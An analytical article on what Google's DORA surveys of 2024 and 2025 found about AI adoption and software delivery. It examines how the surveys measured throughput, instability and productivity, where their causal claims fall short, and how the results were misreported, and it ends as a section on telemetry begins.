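# What Google's DORA reports found about AI adoption and software delivery

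## How DORA's survey measures AI use and software delivery

DORA is a research programme at Google that studies how software teams work and how well they get changes to their users. In its 2024 survey, people who used AI more reported higher productivity but slower and less stable delivery. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) called these results "somewhat paradoxical". A year later, greater AI use was associated with faster delivery, but still with less stable delivery. The productivity and delivery results come from the same questionnaire, so they depend heavily on what DORA asked and how it analysed the answers.

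The DORA programme goes back to 2013, when Gene Kim, Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble worked together on the State of DevOps research. (DevOps is the practice of combining writing software with running it.) Kim writes in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that this work became the basis for a group called DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA). Google bought the group in 2018 and placed it in its cloud business.

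Other companies sponsor the reports and help find respondents. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, partly credited sponsors when the number of respondents grew 3.6-fold in 2023. He was speaking to LinearB, an engineering-metrics company and one of the sponsors, in its *What does this year's Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023 mean for your team?* (2023).

Google also sells AI tools to the people DORA surveys, so it has a stake in how AI adoption is portrayed. *Get better at getting better* (Harvey and Park, 2025) invited people to take that year's survey, and Park is a senior product marketing manager. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) presented the results on Google Cloud's blog, on a page that carried an advertisement for Gemini Enterprise. None of this shows that anyone distorted a finding, and the 2024 result on delivery was poor advertising for AI tools.

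### From commit to production

Change lead time is the time between committing a change, or recording it in the team's shared version-control system, and deploying it to production, the live system that customers use. For example, if a developer commits a correction to an online shop's tax calculation at ten o'clock on Tuesday, and the team deploys it at the same time on Thursday after code review and automated tests, the change lead time is 48 hours. Any time that AI saved the developer while writing the code does not shorten the lead time, because the measurement starts at the commit. Deployment frequency is how often the team puts changes into production.

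Suppose the new version then breaks the checkout page, and the team restores the old one after forty minutes. The failed deployment recovery time is forty minutes. The deployment also counts towards the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a problem needing immediate repair. If the tests had caught the fault on Wednesday, it would not have counted, because DORA regards stopping a faulty change before production as a sign that the process works. The following week, customers complain of wrong totals on gift cards, and the team ships an unplanned fix, which counts towards the rework rate. If two of the team's twenty deployments failed and three were unplanned fixes, its change failure rate is 10% and its rework rate is 15%.

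For years DORA used only the first four of these measures, the "four keys". According to DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), the change failure rate correlated strongly with the other three, but statistical tests did not support combining all four into a single score. The researchers had long suspected that the change failure rate reflected how much repair work a team has to do. They added the rework question in 2024 to test this, and found that the two measures were related.

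The researchers therefore split software delivery performance into stability and throughput. Stability now consists of the change failure rate and the rework rate. Throughput consists of lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time, which used to count towards stability. A fall in throughput can mean that ordinary changes take longer to reach users, that repairs do, or both, and the combined score doesn't show which. In 2025 DORA reversed the stability scale and renamed it instability, so a positive link with AI on that scale means that AI use is associated with less stable delivery.

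In the 2024 survey, over half of the teams had throughput and stability at different levels. DORA sorted respondents into four performance groups, still using the original four keys for continuity. The "high" group deployed more often than the "medium" group but had twice the change failure rate, 20% versus 10%. DORA acknowledged that it had chosen to rank the faster group higher.

### From questionnaire to estimate

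DORA based all five delivery measures on respondents' answers, not on telemetry such as deployment logs or incident records. A respondent could therefore report a team's change failure rate without ever having looked it up.

DORA finds most of its respondents through blog posts, email campaigns and social media, and asks them to pass the invitation on. It adds others from recruited panels, mainly to reach under-represented people and certain industries. The result is not a random sample of software professionals, so the researchers compared the make-up of their 2024 respondents with that of Stack Overflow's 2023 developer survey, which had over 90,000 participants, and found no major discrepancies. This gives some reassurance about the mix of roles and countries, but much less about attitudes, because Stack Overflow's participants also chose to take part.

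The 2024 survey had nearly 3,000 respondents. The figure of 39,000 often quoted alongside it is the total for the programme's first decade. Developers made up 29% of the 2024 respondents, managers 23% and senior executives 9%, so many of the answers about delivery came from people not closely involved in deployments. The 2025 survey ran from 13 June to 21 July and had nearly 5,000 respondents.

Many of the individual estimates are based on fewer people than that, because DORA randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questionnaire, three in 2024 and four in 2025. The versions overlapped a good deal, but each covered one subject, such as AI or platform engineering, in depth.

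DORA also interviewed 11 people in 2024 and 78 in 2025. The 2025 interviews produced more than 100 hours of qualitative data, and all but two of the participants lived in the United States. These interviews can suggest why a pattern exists but cannot show how common it is.

DORA's lead researcher, Derek DeBellis, described the survey's drafting in *The science behind DORA*, a newsletter from DX, a company that measures developer productivity. The team generates about 700 candidate questions with help from subject specialists, then tests them for length and difficulty. After the survey closes, the team has three or four weeks to remove bad-faith responses and analyze the rest before the report is due.

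DORA based its 2025 AI adoption score on three questions. It asked how often, over the last three months, respondents had used AI when they met a problem or a task at work, how much they had relied on it, and how much they trusted the quality of AI-generated code. The answer scales, printed in DORA's *Survey Questions*, run from "never" to "always" for the first question and from "not at all" to "a great deal" for the other two. A developer who comes to trust AI more will therefore score higher on adoption even without using it more. DORA built the score differently in 2024, which is one reason to be cautious when comparing the two years.

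DORA measured productivity in two ways. It asked people how AI had affected their productivity, on a seven-point scale from "extremely decreased" to "extremely increased". The headline percentages of people who believe AI helps them come from this question. Separately, and without mentioning AI, it asked how effective and productive they had felt, how much impact their work had had and how often they reached a state of deep focus. The researchers then estimated whether people with higher AI adoption scores gave higher answers. DORA measured software delivery only in this second way, so it didn't ask people whether AI had made their team's deployments faster or safer.

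DORA then turns the answers into scores using factor analysis, which checks whether several questions appear to measure one underlying thing. The team first lets the groupings emerge from the data and then tests the groupings its theory predicts. Deployment frequency and lead time are harder to score because respondents pick a range, such as "between once per day and once per week", which someone has to turn into a number. DeBellis told DX that he sorts the data into performance groups in four different ways and gains confidence if three of them roughly agree. A good result at this stage means that people who report short lead times also tend to report frequent deployments, but it doesn't show that they actually deployed frequently.

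To choose its control variables, DORA draws a causal diagram: a set of boxes joined by arrows, each arrow a claim that one thing influences another. Its own illustration is the correlation between ice cream and shark attacks. Hot weather sends people both to the ice-cream stand and into the sea, so an analyst who wants the effect of ice cream must compare days of equal temperature. In the simplified example that DORA published in 2025, experience, available resources and stable priorities influence both AI adoption and a person's effectiveness, and so all three go into the calculation:

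effectiveness = a + b × AI adoption + c₁ × experience + c₂ × resources + c₃ × stable priorities + error

The number of interest is b, which comes from comparing people who are alike on the three controls but differ in AI adoption. The full model has many more candidate controls, including company size, industry, role and the age of the software.

DORA estimates b with Bayesian statistics, which start with a stated expectation and revise it using the data. The starting expectation in 2025 was sceptical, centred on zero and treating large effects as unlikely. The result is a range of plausible values, of which DORA reports the middle 89%. DORA deliberately chose an arbitrary percentage to discourage people from treating the conventional 95% as a pass mark. In the worked example, which uses 500 invented respondents, b is 0.20, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.26. DORA interprets this as a rise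 of a fifth of a standard deviation in effectiveness for each standard deviation of AI adoption, "not a huge effect, but it's not trivial either".

Such an interval shows the uncertainty that remains if the diagram is correct and the survey answers are accurate. It does not account for errors caused by a missing control variable or by respondents who misjudge their own failure rate.

### What the answers can show about cause

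DORA's methodology chapters acknowledge the limits of their evidence for causation. In 2024, DORA wrote that claiming X causes Y requires a correlation, evidence that X came first, and an account of whatever else might produce the link. The researchers were confident about the correlation, but the order of events was "theoretical, not part of our data", and ruling out other explanations was a "highly theoretical exercise". They had not run an experiment or followed the same people over time. The 2025 methodology accordingly refers to "principled comparisons". The summaries, however, use causal language. The 2024 diagram labels the arrow from AI adoption to delivery performance "Harms", and the 2025 executive summary says AI adoption improves throughput.

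A team's delivery performance may affect how much it uses AI. A team with a growing backlog and a fragile release process may turn to AI because it is in trouble. Heavy AI use and poor delivery would then appear together in a survey even if AI did no damage. A fast, well-organised team may also be the first to try new tools, which would make AI look better than it is.

DORA tests its diagrams against the data, but those tests cannot always show which variable affects the other. In the published example, reversing the arrow between AI adoption and effectiveness would leave the implied pattern of independence among the variables unchanged, so DORA relies on theory to choose the direction.

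DORA can adjust only for differences it measured, such as the age of a service. If deadline pressure drives both AI use and rushed releases, and no survey question covers it, the estimate of b includes its influence. Self-selection adds to the problem, since people decide both whether to use AI and whether to answer a survey about how they work. Each person also reports both their AI use and their outcomes in one sitting, so a cheerful respondent may rate everything well. That would tend to link AI adoption to good outcomes across the board, so it is a poor explanation for the bad delivery results of 2024 but a possible one for some of the good results.

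I find no such excuse available for the last difficulty, which is that one person stands in for a team.

 

DORA's AI score describes an individual, while its delivery measures describe an application that many people work on. To connect the two, DORA assumes that a person is more likely to do something if the surrounding team or organisation does it too. To support this assumption, the researchers simulated two countries with average heights of 6 feet 2 inches and 5 feet 6 inches, drew one person from each a thousand times, and found that the person from the taller country was taller in 97.2% of draws.

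The example is generous because the gap between those countries is more than two and a half times the spread of heights within each. If the gap were half the spread, the same calculation would give the right answer only about 64% of the time. A survey with one respondent per team cannot show how much AI use differs between teams compared with how much it differs among colleagues on the same team. DORA concedes that the noise is "pretty loud" and relies on a large sample to reveal the pattern. A large sample helps with random noise, but it does not correct a consistent bias, such as one introduced by managers who use AI heavily and see few of the failures.

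### The end of the annual survey

In early September 2026, DORA announced that it would not run a survey or publish a report that year, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026), so there is no 2026 survey to compare with those of 2024 and 2025. As late as December 2025, its survey page had still mentioned a coming 2026 edition (DORA, 2025). According to Circei, DORA paused the survey because it had been moving towards qualitative and observational research and wanted to work faster than a yearly cycle allows. The research programme and its community of practitioners continue.

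Circei runs Waydev, which sells engineering analytics, and he acknowledges that it stands to gain from the gap. He thinks the decision is defensible, partly because surveys of this kind record how fast engineers feel they are moving. He most regrets the loss of a common benchmark that let a company compare itself with thousands of others measured in the same way at the same time. He describes DORA as having no product to sell. That is true of engineering dashboards, but Google, which runs DORA, sells AI products.

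In an interview with Coelho (2026), *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, the technology journalist Jennifer Riggins agreed that a yearly survey had become too slow to keep up with AI but doubted that anyone could replace one so broad. The questions remain public, so companies can still ask them of their own staff.

Riggins recalled that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work with little supervision. She also quoted Anthropic's figures for its own code, which rose from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 a day by September. DORA's survey data stop in July 2025, before this increase.

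## The 2024 survey found higher productivity and weaker delivery

In the 2024 survey, 75.9% of respondents relied on AI for at least part of their daily work. Among those whose jobs included each task, 74.9% used AI to write code and 71.2% used it to summarise information. Respondents most often used AI through chatbots. DORA dated the survey to early 2024, but its lead researcher, DeBellis, later said the data came from May or June. Either way, the results reflect tools from more than two years ago.

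Three-quarters of respondents said AI had raised their productivity over the previous three months. A quarter called the gain moderate and 10% called it extreme, which leaves about 40% who reported a slight one. Fewer than one in ten reported any loss. In an interview for DX's *DORA’s latest research on AI impact*, DeBellis said leaders thought AI was helping its users much more than the users themselves thought it was.

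Trust in AI lagged well behind its use. When DORA asked how much people trusted the quality of AI-generated code, 27.3% answered "a little" and 11.9% "not at all", which together make the widely quoted 39%. Only 24% trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal", according to DeBellis and Storer (2024), in *DORA Report Preview*. DORA also reported that 87.9% had some trust in the code, but this overlaps with the 39% because it includes everyone who answered "a little". Several interviewees expected to correct what AI gave them. DORA concluded that AI-generated code can be worth having when it is mostly right and someone checks it.

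### The estimates

DORA's 2024 adoption score combined seven questions about reliance on AI. One covered reliance in general, and the other six covered particular tasks, such as writing code, documentation and tests. DORA measured reliance rather than frequency of use because someone may write documentation only a few times a month and still consider it central to the job.

The table shows the estimated change in each outcome for a 25% increase in AI adoption. DORA charted an 89% interval around each estimate but did not give the numerical bounds, so the table includes only the central values.

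| Outcome | Estimated change | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | +2.6% | How often they reached deep focus |
| Job satisfaction | +2.2% | How they felt about their job as a whole |
| Productivity | +2.1% | Whether they worked effectively, were productive and created value |
| Time on valuable work | −2.6% | Share of working time |
| Time on toil | +0.4% | Share of working time on repetitive manual work |
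| Burnout | −0.6% | Agreement with four statements, such as feeling burned out |
| Documentation quality | +7.5% | Whether internal documents were reliable, easy to find and up to date |
| Code quality | +3.4% | Satisfaction with the application's code |
| Code complexity | −1.8% | How much complexity had hindered the application |
| Technical debt | −0.8% | How much old shortcuts in the code had hindered their productivity |
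| Code review speed | +3.1% | Usual time to complete a review |
| Approval speed | +1.3% | Usual time from proposing a change to approval |
| Cross-functional coordination | +0.1% | Whether they worked well with colleagues in other roles |
| Delivery throughput | −1.5% | Lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time |
| Delivery stability | −7.2% | Change failure rate and rework rate |
| Team performance | +1.4% | Whether the team was efficient, adaptable and reliable |
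| Product performance | +0.2% | Whether the product was useful, usable, fast, secure and available |
| Organisational performance | +2.3% | Whether the organisation met goals such as profit and customer numbers |

DORA's later corrections did not change these figures. Its errata page lists dozens of changes to the report, but those to the AI charts affect only labels, titles and wording. The only corrected effect, a burnout figure of −9.9%, is in a chart about leadership. DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) reprinted the AI estimates unchanged, but one chapter describes burnout as unchanged while another lists "less burnout" among the benefits. The estimated effect was −0.6%, so "unchanged" is the safer description.

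### How to read the two delivery figures

DeBellis told DX that the 25% is "an arbitrary number". His team could have picked 50% or 100%, but wanted a change that did not sound like much effort. He compared it to another 15 or 20 minutes of AI use a day. The comparison is rough because none of the seven questions asked about minutes.

DORA does not specify whether it means 25% of a person's starting score or 25% of the whole scale. The general reliance question has five possible answers, from "not at all" to "extensively". If the answers are scored from 0 to 4, a quarter of the scale is one full step, such as from "minimally" to "somewhat". A quarter of the starting score is only a quarter of a step for someone at "minimally", and nothing for someone who does not use AI. DX's Abi Noda suggested to DeBellis that going from no AI to about 90 minutes a day would make a person about 10% more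 productive, and DeBellis agreed. This assumes each additional 20 minutes has the same effect, wherever the person starts.

DORA measured how much each respondent relied on AI, so the 25% is not a share of staff on either reading. TechTarget's *Google DORA* described the result as applying to each 25% increase in "an organization's AI adoption", which could suggest a company giving AI tools to a quarter more of its developers.

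The percentages in the results are also hard to interpret. DORA's charts label them as the estimated percentage change in the outcome, and for delivery the outcome is a score. Elsewhere, DORA plots productivity on a scale from 0 to 10, and the delivery scores appear to use the same range. A 7.2% drop would lower a stability score of 8 to 7.4 if the percentage is relative to that score, or to 7.3 if it is relative to the full ten points. DeBellis described the productivity estimate as a change in a "latent construct", meaning something the researchers infer from several answers, and said it was hard to turn into anything concrete.

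The −7.2% is a change in a score that combines respondents' percentages for failures and unplanned fixes, so it does not mean that a team with a 10% change failure rate would go to 17.2%. DORA did not publish the formula for the score, and the size of the change depends on it. Suppose the score were ten times the average share of deployments that avoid each problem. A team with 10% failures and 15% unplanned fixes would score 8.75. A 7.2% fall would take the score to 8.12, and the average of the two problem rates would rise from 12.5% to 18.8%, or 6.3 percentage points. For a team that started with a score of 6, the same fall would add only 4.3 points. DORA's real score came from factor analysis, which can weight and scale the answers differently, so the true change could be smaller or larger than either example, but it is not necessarily trivial.

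The throughput figure is even harder to convert into real units, because respondents answered in ranges. A 1.5% lower score does not mean, for example, that a 48-hour lead time grows by 43 minutes.

DORA was also less sure of the throughput result than of the stability result. It called the effect on throughput "small, but likely negative", which leaves room for no effect, but called the effect on stability larger without that hedge. The evidence for weaker stability is therefore considerably better than the evidence for slower delivery. The percentages don't show that AI adoption had almost five times as strong a link with stability as with throughput, because 1% of one score may not represent the same amount of real change as 1% of the other. They also can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures, because DORA began reporting effects in standard deviations that year, as Harvey explained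 to TechTarget.

The same survey associated a 25% increase in transformational leadership, a style in which managers inspire and support their staff, with 9% higher productivity, more than four times the figure for AI. People who used an internal developer platform, a shared set of in-house tools for building and releasing software, reported 8% lower throughput and 14% lower stability than people who did not. Comparing users with non-users is a bigger contrast than a 25% increase in AI adoption. One explanation DORA suggested is that teams with unstable software build platforms to fix the problem, just as struggling teams may turn to AI.

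Many accounts left out these qualifications. InfoQ (2024) reported a drop of 1.5% in throughput and 7.2% in stability "for environments where AI had been adopted", without mentioning that these figures were for a 25% increase in AI adoption. HashiCorp's *AI is making developers faster, but at a cost* said that teams using AI "say they experience" these reductions, but DORA estimated them, rather than collecting them from teams, by an adjusted comparison of people who relied on AI to different degrees.

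DORA is partly responsible for the confusion, because it headed this part of its report "AI is hurting delivery performance". Harvey and DeBellis (2024) were more careful in Google's announcement, *Highlights from the 10th DORA report*, where they wrote that AI adoption "may negatively impact" delivery.

Noda told DeBellis that when DX groups developers by how much they use AI, without adjusting for other differences, the heavier users often have higher throughput. He suspected that prolific developers also tend to adopt new tools early. DORA's throughput estimate is near zero, so different controls could plausibly change its sign.

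### Less time on valuable work

People who relied more on AI reported spending a smaller share of their time on work they considered valuable, while their time on toil barely changed. This surprised DORA, because AI is supposed to reduce toil and leave more time for valuable work. It was also unexpected because these people reported higher job satisfaction, productivity and flow, which had usually risen and fallen with time spent on valuable work.

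DORA's explanation is the "vacuum hypothesis". AI helps most with tasks that developers already value, such as coding, and helps little with meetings and bureaucracy. Developers finish the valuable work sooner, and other tasks fill the time saved. For example, suppose a developer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on valuable work, and AI saves half an hour of that, which then goes to other tasks. The developer produces just as much, but the valuable share of the week falls from 50% to 48.75%. That is a relative drop of 2.5%, close to DORA's estimate.

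This would also explain why people were no less satisfied. Interviewees tended to judge their work by its effect on others, and writing the code faster does not reduce that effect.

The hypothesis is incomplete, however, because if other tasks fill the spare time without increasing toil, people must count those tasks as neither valuable nor toilsome. The survey wording may explain this. DORA defined toil for respondents as "repetitive and manual work with limited long-term value", and respondents might well not count an extra planning meeting as toil. Checking AI-generated code could also seem neither valuable nor toilsome to them.

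Another possibility is that AI changes what people regard as valuable. In September 2024, DORA interviewed ten development professionals about what gave their work value. Their answers included its usefulness to the world, pay, recognition, the worth of the skill itself, and enjoyment. Someone who enjoys solving problems by hand may get less out of approving a machine's solution. That person could spend as many hours coding as before but consider fewer of them valuable.

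The survey cannot separate these explanations. DeBellis doubts that someone who reports spending 40% of their time on valuable work would measure at exactly 40%, so he relies only on large differences between answers, such as 10% and 70%. To get better figures, he suggested asking people during the day whether their current task was valuable and matching their replies to activity logs.

### Better code but less stable releases

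The lower throughput was more surprising than the lower stability. DeBellis told DX that lower stability alone would have been "a pretty easy story", in which developers trust AI too much, make huge changes and break things. People who relied more on AI also reported better documentation, simpler code, and faster reviews and approvals, all of which DORA's earlier research had linked to better delivery. When review happens between commit and deployment, faster review should shorten the change lead time unless another stage slows down.

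Some of the contradiction may come from how DORA measured quality. It asked people how satisfied they were with the code and how much the code's complexity had hindered the application, but did not inspect the code itself. A developer who can ask a chatbot to explain a complicated function may feel less hindered by it, even though the function is no simpler. DORA itself suggested that people might accept lower-quality code when AI helps them understand it.

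Faster reviews may not be better reviews. DORA warned that people might be relying on AI too heavily in reviews or trusting its code too much. If a reviewer approves a change in ten minutes that would once have taken an hour, and misses a fault, review speed improves but the change failure rate gets worse. In that case, faster reviews would help explain the weaker delivery that the survey found.

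RedMonk, which has Google as a client, proposed in *DORA Report 2024* (2024) that writing code had never been the bottleneck. Speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck does little for the whole process. This explains well why individual gains fail to reach the customer, but it does not by itself explain why releases would become less stable.

DORA hypothesized that delivery worsened because AI leads developers to release larger changes, which are slower to deliver and more likely to fail. Tacho's *2024 DORA report summary* presents this as the established reason. None of the published 2024 survey questions were about the size of changes, so the survey could not have tested the hypothesis.

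## The 2025 survey found higher throughput and continued instability

By the summer of 2025, 90% of DORA's respondents used AI at work, up 14 percentage points from 76% the previous year. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025), Google's announcement of the results, mistakenly called this a 14% increase; the relative increase was about 18%. The typical user had 16 months' experience with AI and had spent two hours using it on their last working day.

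Some accounts may give adoption as 95% instead of 90%. The 95% figure appears in the executive summary of version 2025.1 of DORA's report, the first version released, while its adoption chapter gives 90%. The 95% probably comes from a chart that covers only AI users, 5% of whom said they did not rely on AI at all. The other 95% of users make up about 86% of all respondents. The errata page from DORA (2025), last updated on 25 September 2025, corrects a repeated word and some chart labels but not the 95% figure. The figure to cite for adoption is 90%, with the version number.

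More than 80% of respondents said AI had raised their productivity, and about half of those called the gain slight. On code quality, 59% saw an improvement and 10% saw harm. The share with little or no trust in AI-generated code fell from 39% in 2024 to 30%, as people moved to the middle answer, "somewhat". The share who trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal" stayed at 24%.

In DORA's 2025 survey, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in "agent mode", in which it works in the background and may change code without direct oversight. About 17% used it at least once a day. The survey's estimates therefore mostly describe people who chatted with an AI or accepted its code completions, and may not hold for teams that hand whole tasks to agents.

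### What people with higher AI adoption reported

DORA estimated how ten outcomes differed between people who had different levels of AI adoption but were alike on its control variables. It now expressed each difference in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) per standard deviation of AI adoption.

DORA plotted its estimates with 89% intervals but did not publish the numerical values. The table therefore shows only the direction of each estimate, in DORA's order from largest to smallest.

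| Outcome | People with higher AI adoption reported | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effectiveness | More | Same direction, under the name "productivity" |
| Delivery instability | More | Same direction |
| Organisational performance | Better | Same direction |
| Time on valuable work | A larger share | Reversed |
| Code quality | Better | Same direction |
| Product performance | Better | Near zero in 2024 |
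| Delivery throughput | Higher | Reversed |
| Team performance | Better | Same direction |
| Burnout | About the same | Near zero in 2024 |
| Friction (how far it hindered their work) | About the same | No matching measure |

The chart's axis runs from −0.05 to 0.20, so the largest estimates are at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. A person one standard deviation above average in AI adoption would be at about the 58th percentile of effectiveness, rather than the 50th, if the estimate were 0.20, and at the 52nd if it were 0.05.

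Instability ranks second in this order and throughput seventh. Because the outcomes now share a unit, the ranking suggests that AI adoption was more strongly linked to unstable delivery than to fast delivery, but the size of the difference is unclear without the numbers.

DORA also found that developers with higher AI adoption reported more pride in their work, but no difference in how meaningful it seemed or how connected they felt to others. They also placed more importance on memorising programming syntax, a skill one might expect AI to make obsolete, but DORA drew no conclusion from this finding.

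### Why nobody can subtract one year from the other

DORA's throughput estimate for AI adoption was slightly negative in 2024 and positive in 2025. The change does not show that teams sped up, because DORA surveyed a new group of people each year. The comparison within each survey also changed. About a quarter of respondents in 2024 did not rely on AI at all, whereas only a tenth did not use it in 2025, so the later estimates mostly compare light users with heavy ones.

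DORA also changed its adoption score. The 2024 questions about particular tasks, such as writing code, gave developers more ways to score highly than managers. DORA designed the 2025 score to avoid this.

But the new score includes trust, and developers have good reason to trust a tool when their AI-written changes reach production quickly and without trouble. That would push the throughput estimate up even if AI did not speed up delivery. It should also push the instability estimate down, yet that estimate stayed positive. The new score might therefore help explain the reversal on throughput, but it makes the instability result harder to dismiss.

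Finally, the units differ. Converting DORA's 2024 percentages into standard deviations would require knowing how widely the 2024 scores were spread. DORA's 2025 report also mistakenly restates the 2024 estimate of a 7.2% decrease in stability as a 7.2% increase in instability. If a stability score falls by 7.2%, from 8 out of 10 to 7.42, instability on the reversed scale rises from 2 to 2.58, a 29% increase.

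The change of sign supports only the modest conclusion that using AI does not inevitably slow delivery. In mid-2025, people who had adopted AI more fully reported somewhat faster delivery than similar people who had not. The 2024 estimate was close to zero, and a different sample or score alone could have reversed its sign. Gene Kim, in his foreword, calls the earlier result "the DORA 2024 anomaly".

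DORA interprets the change as adaptation, because people and organisations had another year to learn the tools and adjust, and the models improved. These explanations are plausible, but DORA did not test whether any of them caused the reversal. It also says that its data are poorly suited to explaining why throughput changed and instability did not. Harvey, who was unsurprised, told TechTarget (2025) that teams are always under pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second".

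The reversal on valuable work shows how easy it is to explain a result after seeing it. In 2024 DORA suggested that AI sped up the work people valued and that other tasks filled the time saved. In 2025 it suggested that people hand tedious tasks to AI and spend the time saved on problem-solving and design. Both explanations fit the results they were meant to explain, but DORA came up with them after seeing those results.

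The instability finding is better supported than either reversal because it appeared in the same direction in two surveys with different respondents and different adoption scores.

### Does AI make instability less harmful?

DORA tested whether instability does less damage where AI adoption is high. This is a version of the argument that a few more failures may not matter if AI helps a team ship faster, because the team can also fix them faster.

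A standard way to run such a test is to add an interaction, a term that multiplies two variables together:

product performance = a + b × instability + c × AI adoption + d × (instability × AI adoption) + controls + error

The effect of one more unit of instability is then b + d × AI adoption. If instability harms the product, b is negative. If AI reduces that harm, d is positive, and the effect moves towards zero as adoption rises.

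DORA found no evidence of any softening. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout, and DORA concluded that the argument "does not hold up". It published no figures for this test. DORA also expects interactions to be small and treats them more sceptically than ordinary effects, so it could have missed a weak softening effect.

The result rules out less than DORA's conclusion implies. DORA tested whether AI reduces the harm of each failure, not whether AI's benefits outweigh the harm of the additional failures. Its main estimates suggest that they do, since people with higher AI adoption reported more instability but, on balance, slightly better products and about the same level of burnout.

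The same report also links good internal platforms to slightly more instability, but DORA calls that increase a manageable trade-off for better performance. DORA may be right in both cases, though it would need to show why failures are acceptable when they accompany a platform but not when they accompany AI.

Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, later summarised the findings as AI improving throughput "often at the cost of stability". This suggests that the same teams gained throughput and lost stability. DORA's published results do not establish this, because DORA estimated AI's link to throughput separately from its link to stability.

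### The amplifier claim

DORA's main conclusion in 2025 was that AI acts as an amplifier, making strong organisations stronger and worsening the problems of weak ones (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, 2025). Harvey gave a conference talk on this idea, *AI is an Amplifier* (2026).

One argument for the claim fails because it relies on team profiles that did not take AI adoption into account. DORA sorted respondents' teams into seven profiles, from those facing "foundational challenges" to "harmonious high-achievers", using eight measures that included delivery, burnout and product performance. Introducing DORA's (2025) companion guide on using AI well, Google Cloud pointed to the variation among these teams and concluded that how they use AI is "a critical factor". But teams differed in performance long before they had AI, and the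 profiles cannot show how much of the difference comes from it.

Kim cites Adidas, where teams that could release software independently and got fast feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30% from AI, while teams tied closely to the company's central business systems gained little or nothing. This is one company's account of its own pilot, and it fits only half of the claim, because the teams that gained little did not get worse.

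The main evidence is the DORA AI Capabilities Model. DORA used interviews, expert advice and earlier research to choose 15 practices that might affect how well AI works for a team. It then tested whether each practice changed the link between AI adoption and the outcomes, and kept the seven with substantial evidence of an interaction.

| Capability | What DORA asked about | Where the capability was stronger, higher AI adoption went with |
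|---|---|---|
| Clear AI policy | Whether people know which tools they may use and feel that AI use is supported and expected | Larger gains in individual effectiveness and organisational performance; less friction; with less certainty, a larger gain in throughput |
| Healthy data | Whether internal data is good, accessible and unified | A larger gain in organisational performance |
| AI access to internal data | Whether AI tools can draw on company information, and how often people use them to do so | Larger gains in individual effectiveness and code quality |
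| Version control | How often people commit changes and how often they undo them | With frequent commits, a larger gain in individual effectiveness; with frequent undoing, a larger gain in team performance |
| Small batches | Lines per change, changes per release and length of tasks | A larger gain in product performance; less friction; a smaller gain in individual effectiveness |
| User focus | Whether users' experience is the team's priority | A gain in team performance, which turned into a loss where user focus was low |
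| Internal platform | How many of 12 good characteristics the platform has | A larger gain in organisational performance; more friction |

DORA's finding on AI policy supports policies that are clear and encourage AI use, but it provides little evidence for DORA's claim that clarity matters rather than content. Two of the four questions behind the score ask whether the organisation expects people to use AI and whether it supports them in experimenting with it, so a company with a clear ban on AI would score badly on both.

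DORA writes that the gain in individual effectiveness from AI is "slightly reduced" when teams work in small batches. Its chart shows a bigger difference than that, from a large increase among teams with very large batches to no substantiated effect among teams with very small ones. DORA takes this as support for its theory that AI makes people feel effective mainly by helping them produce a lot of code quickly. It considers the loss acceptable because it sees individual effectiveness only as a means to better products and better working lives.

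### One interaction worked through

The most striking result concerns user focus. DORA measured it by asking how much people agreed that creating value for users is their focus, that users' experience is their top priority, and that focusing on the user is key to the business.

With an interaction in the model, the link between AI adoption and team performance depends on a team's user focus:

link with AI adoption = c + d × user focus

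DORA did not publish c or d, so this example uses invented values of 0.02 for c and 0.08 for d, with user focus measured in standard deviations from the average. For a team with average user focus, the link between AI adoption and team performance is 0.02, which is close to zero. For a team one standard deviation above average, it is 0.02 + 0.08, or 0.10. For a team two standard deviations below, it is 0.02 − 0.16, or −0.14, so people who had adopted AI more fully would report worse team performance than similar people who had not.

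DORA's chart shows a large decrease where user focus is lowest, no substantiated effect in the middle, and only a small increase where user focus is highest. The evidence of harm at low user focus is therefore stronger than the evidence of benefit at high user focus.

User focus may matter because a team that does not know what its users need can use AI to build the wrong things faster. But it may also be a sign of something else, such as good management or a product that people care about. In that case, persuading a team to put users first might not change what AI does for it.

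### How far the evidence reaches

DORA reports an interaction for 15 of the 70 possible pairs of seven capabilities and ten outcomes. The smaller gain in effectiveness with small batches and the greater friction with good platforms are the two unwelcome ones. DORA also found an interaction outside the model. AI adoption was more strongly linked with organisational performance where teams regularly mapped and improved the path of work from idea to customer. DORA does not name all the candidates it dropped or report how many people each test covered.

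This is evidence that circumstances matter, but it does not establish a general rule about strengths and weaknesses. User focus is the only capability whose absence turned a gain into a loss. For most of the others, DORA's charts show no substantiated effect of AI where the capability was weakest, though people who seldom committed their changes still had a medium-sized gain in effectiveness. The greater friction with good platforms counts against such a rule, because there a strength of the organisation made the result worse. DORA suggests that these platforms block inappropriate uses of AI, which heavy users would experience as friction.

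When Storer and DeBellis (2025) introduced the model, they described it more narrowly, as a guide to practices that "amplify the benefits of AI". The data fit that description much better than they fit the claim about struggling organisations.

The model also includes little about software delivery. Only one of its 15 interactions, the one with a clear AI policy, involves throughput, and DORA was less certain of it than of the others. None involves instability, which does not appear in DORA's diagram of the model. DORA recommends that teams get good at undoing changes, since AI can increase both the volume of changes and the instability of releases. It acknowledges that relying on this "does not directly reduce instability", but suspects that it helps teams recover when a large batch of code goes wrong.

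## DORA's explanations compared with system records and experiments

DORA has suggested that AI helps individual developers more than it helps delivery because changes have grown too large, the steps after coding have not kept up, and teams need time to adjust. Its surveys could not settle whether these explanations are right. Telemetry can test parts of them, since development tools record how large each change is, how long it waits for review and whether its tests pass.

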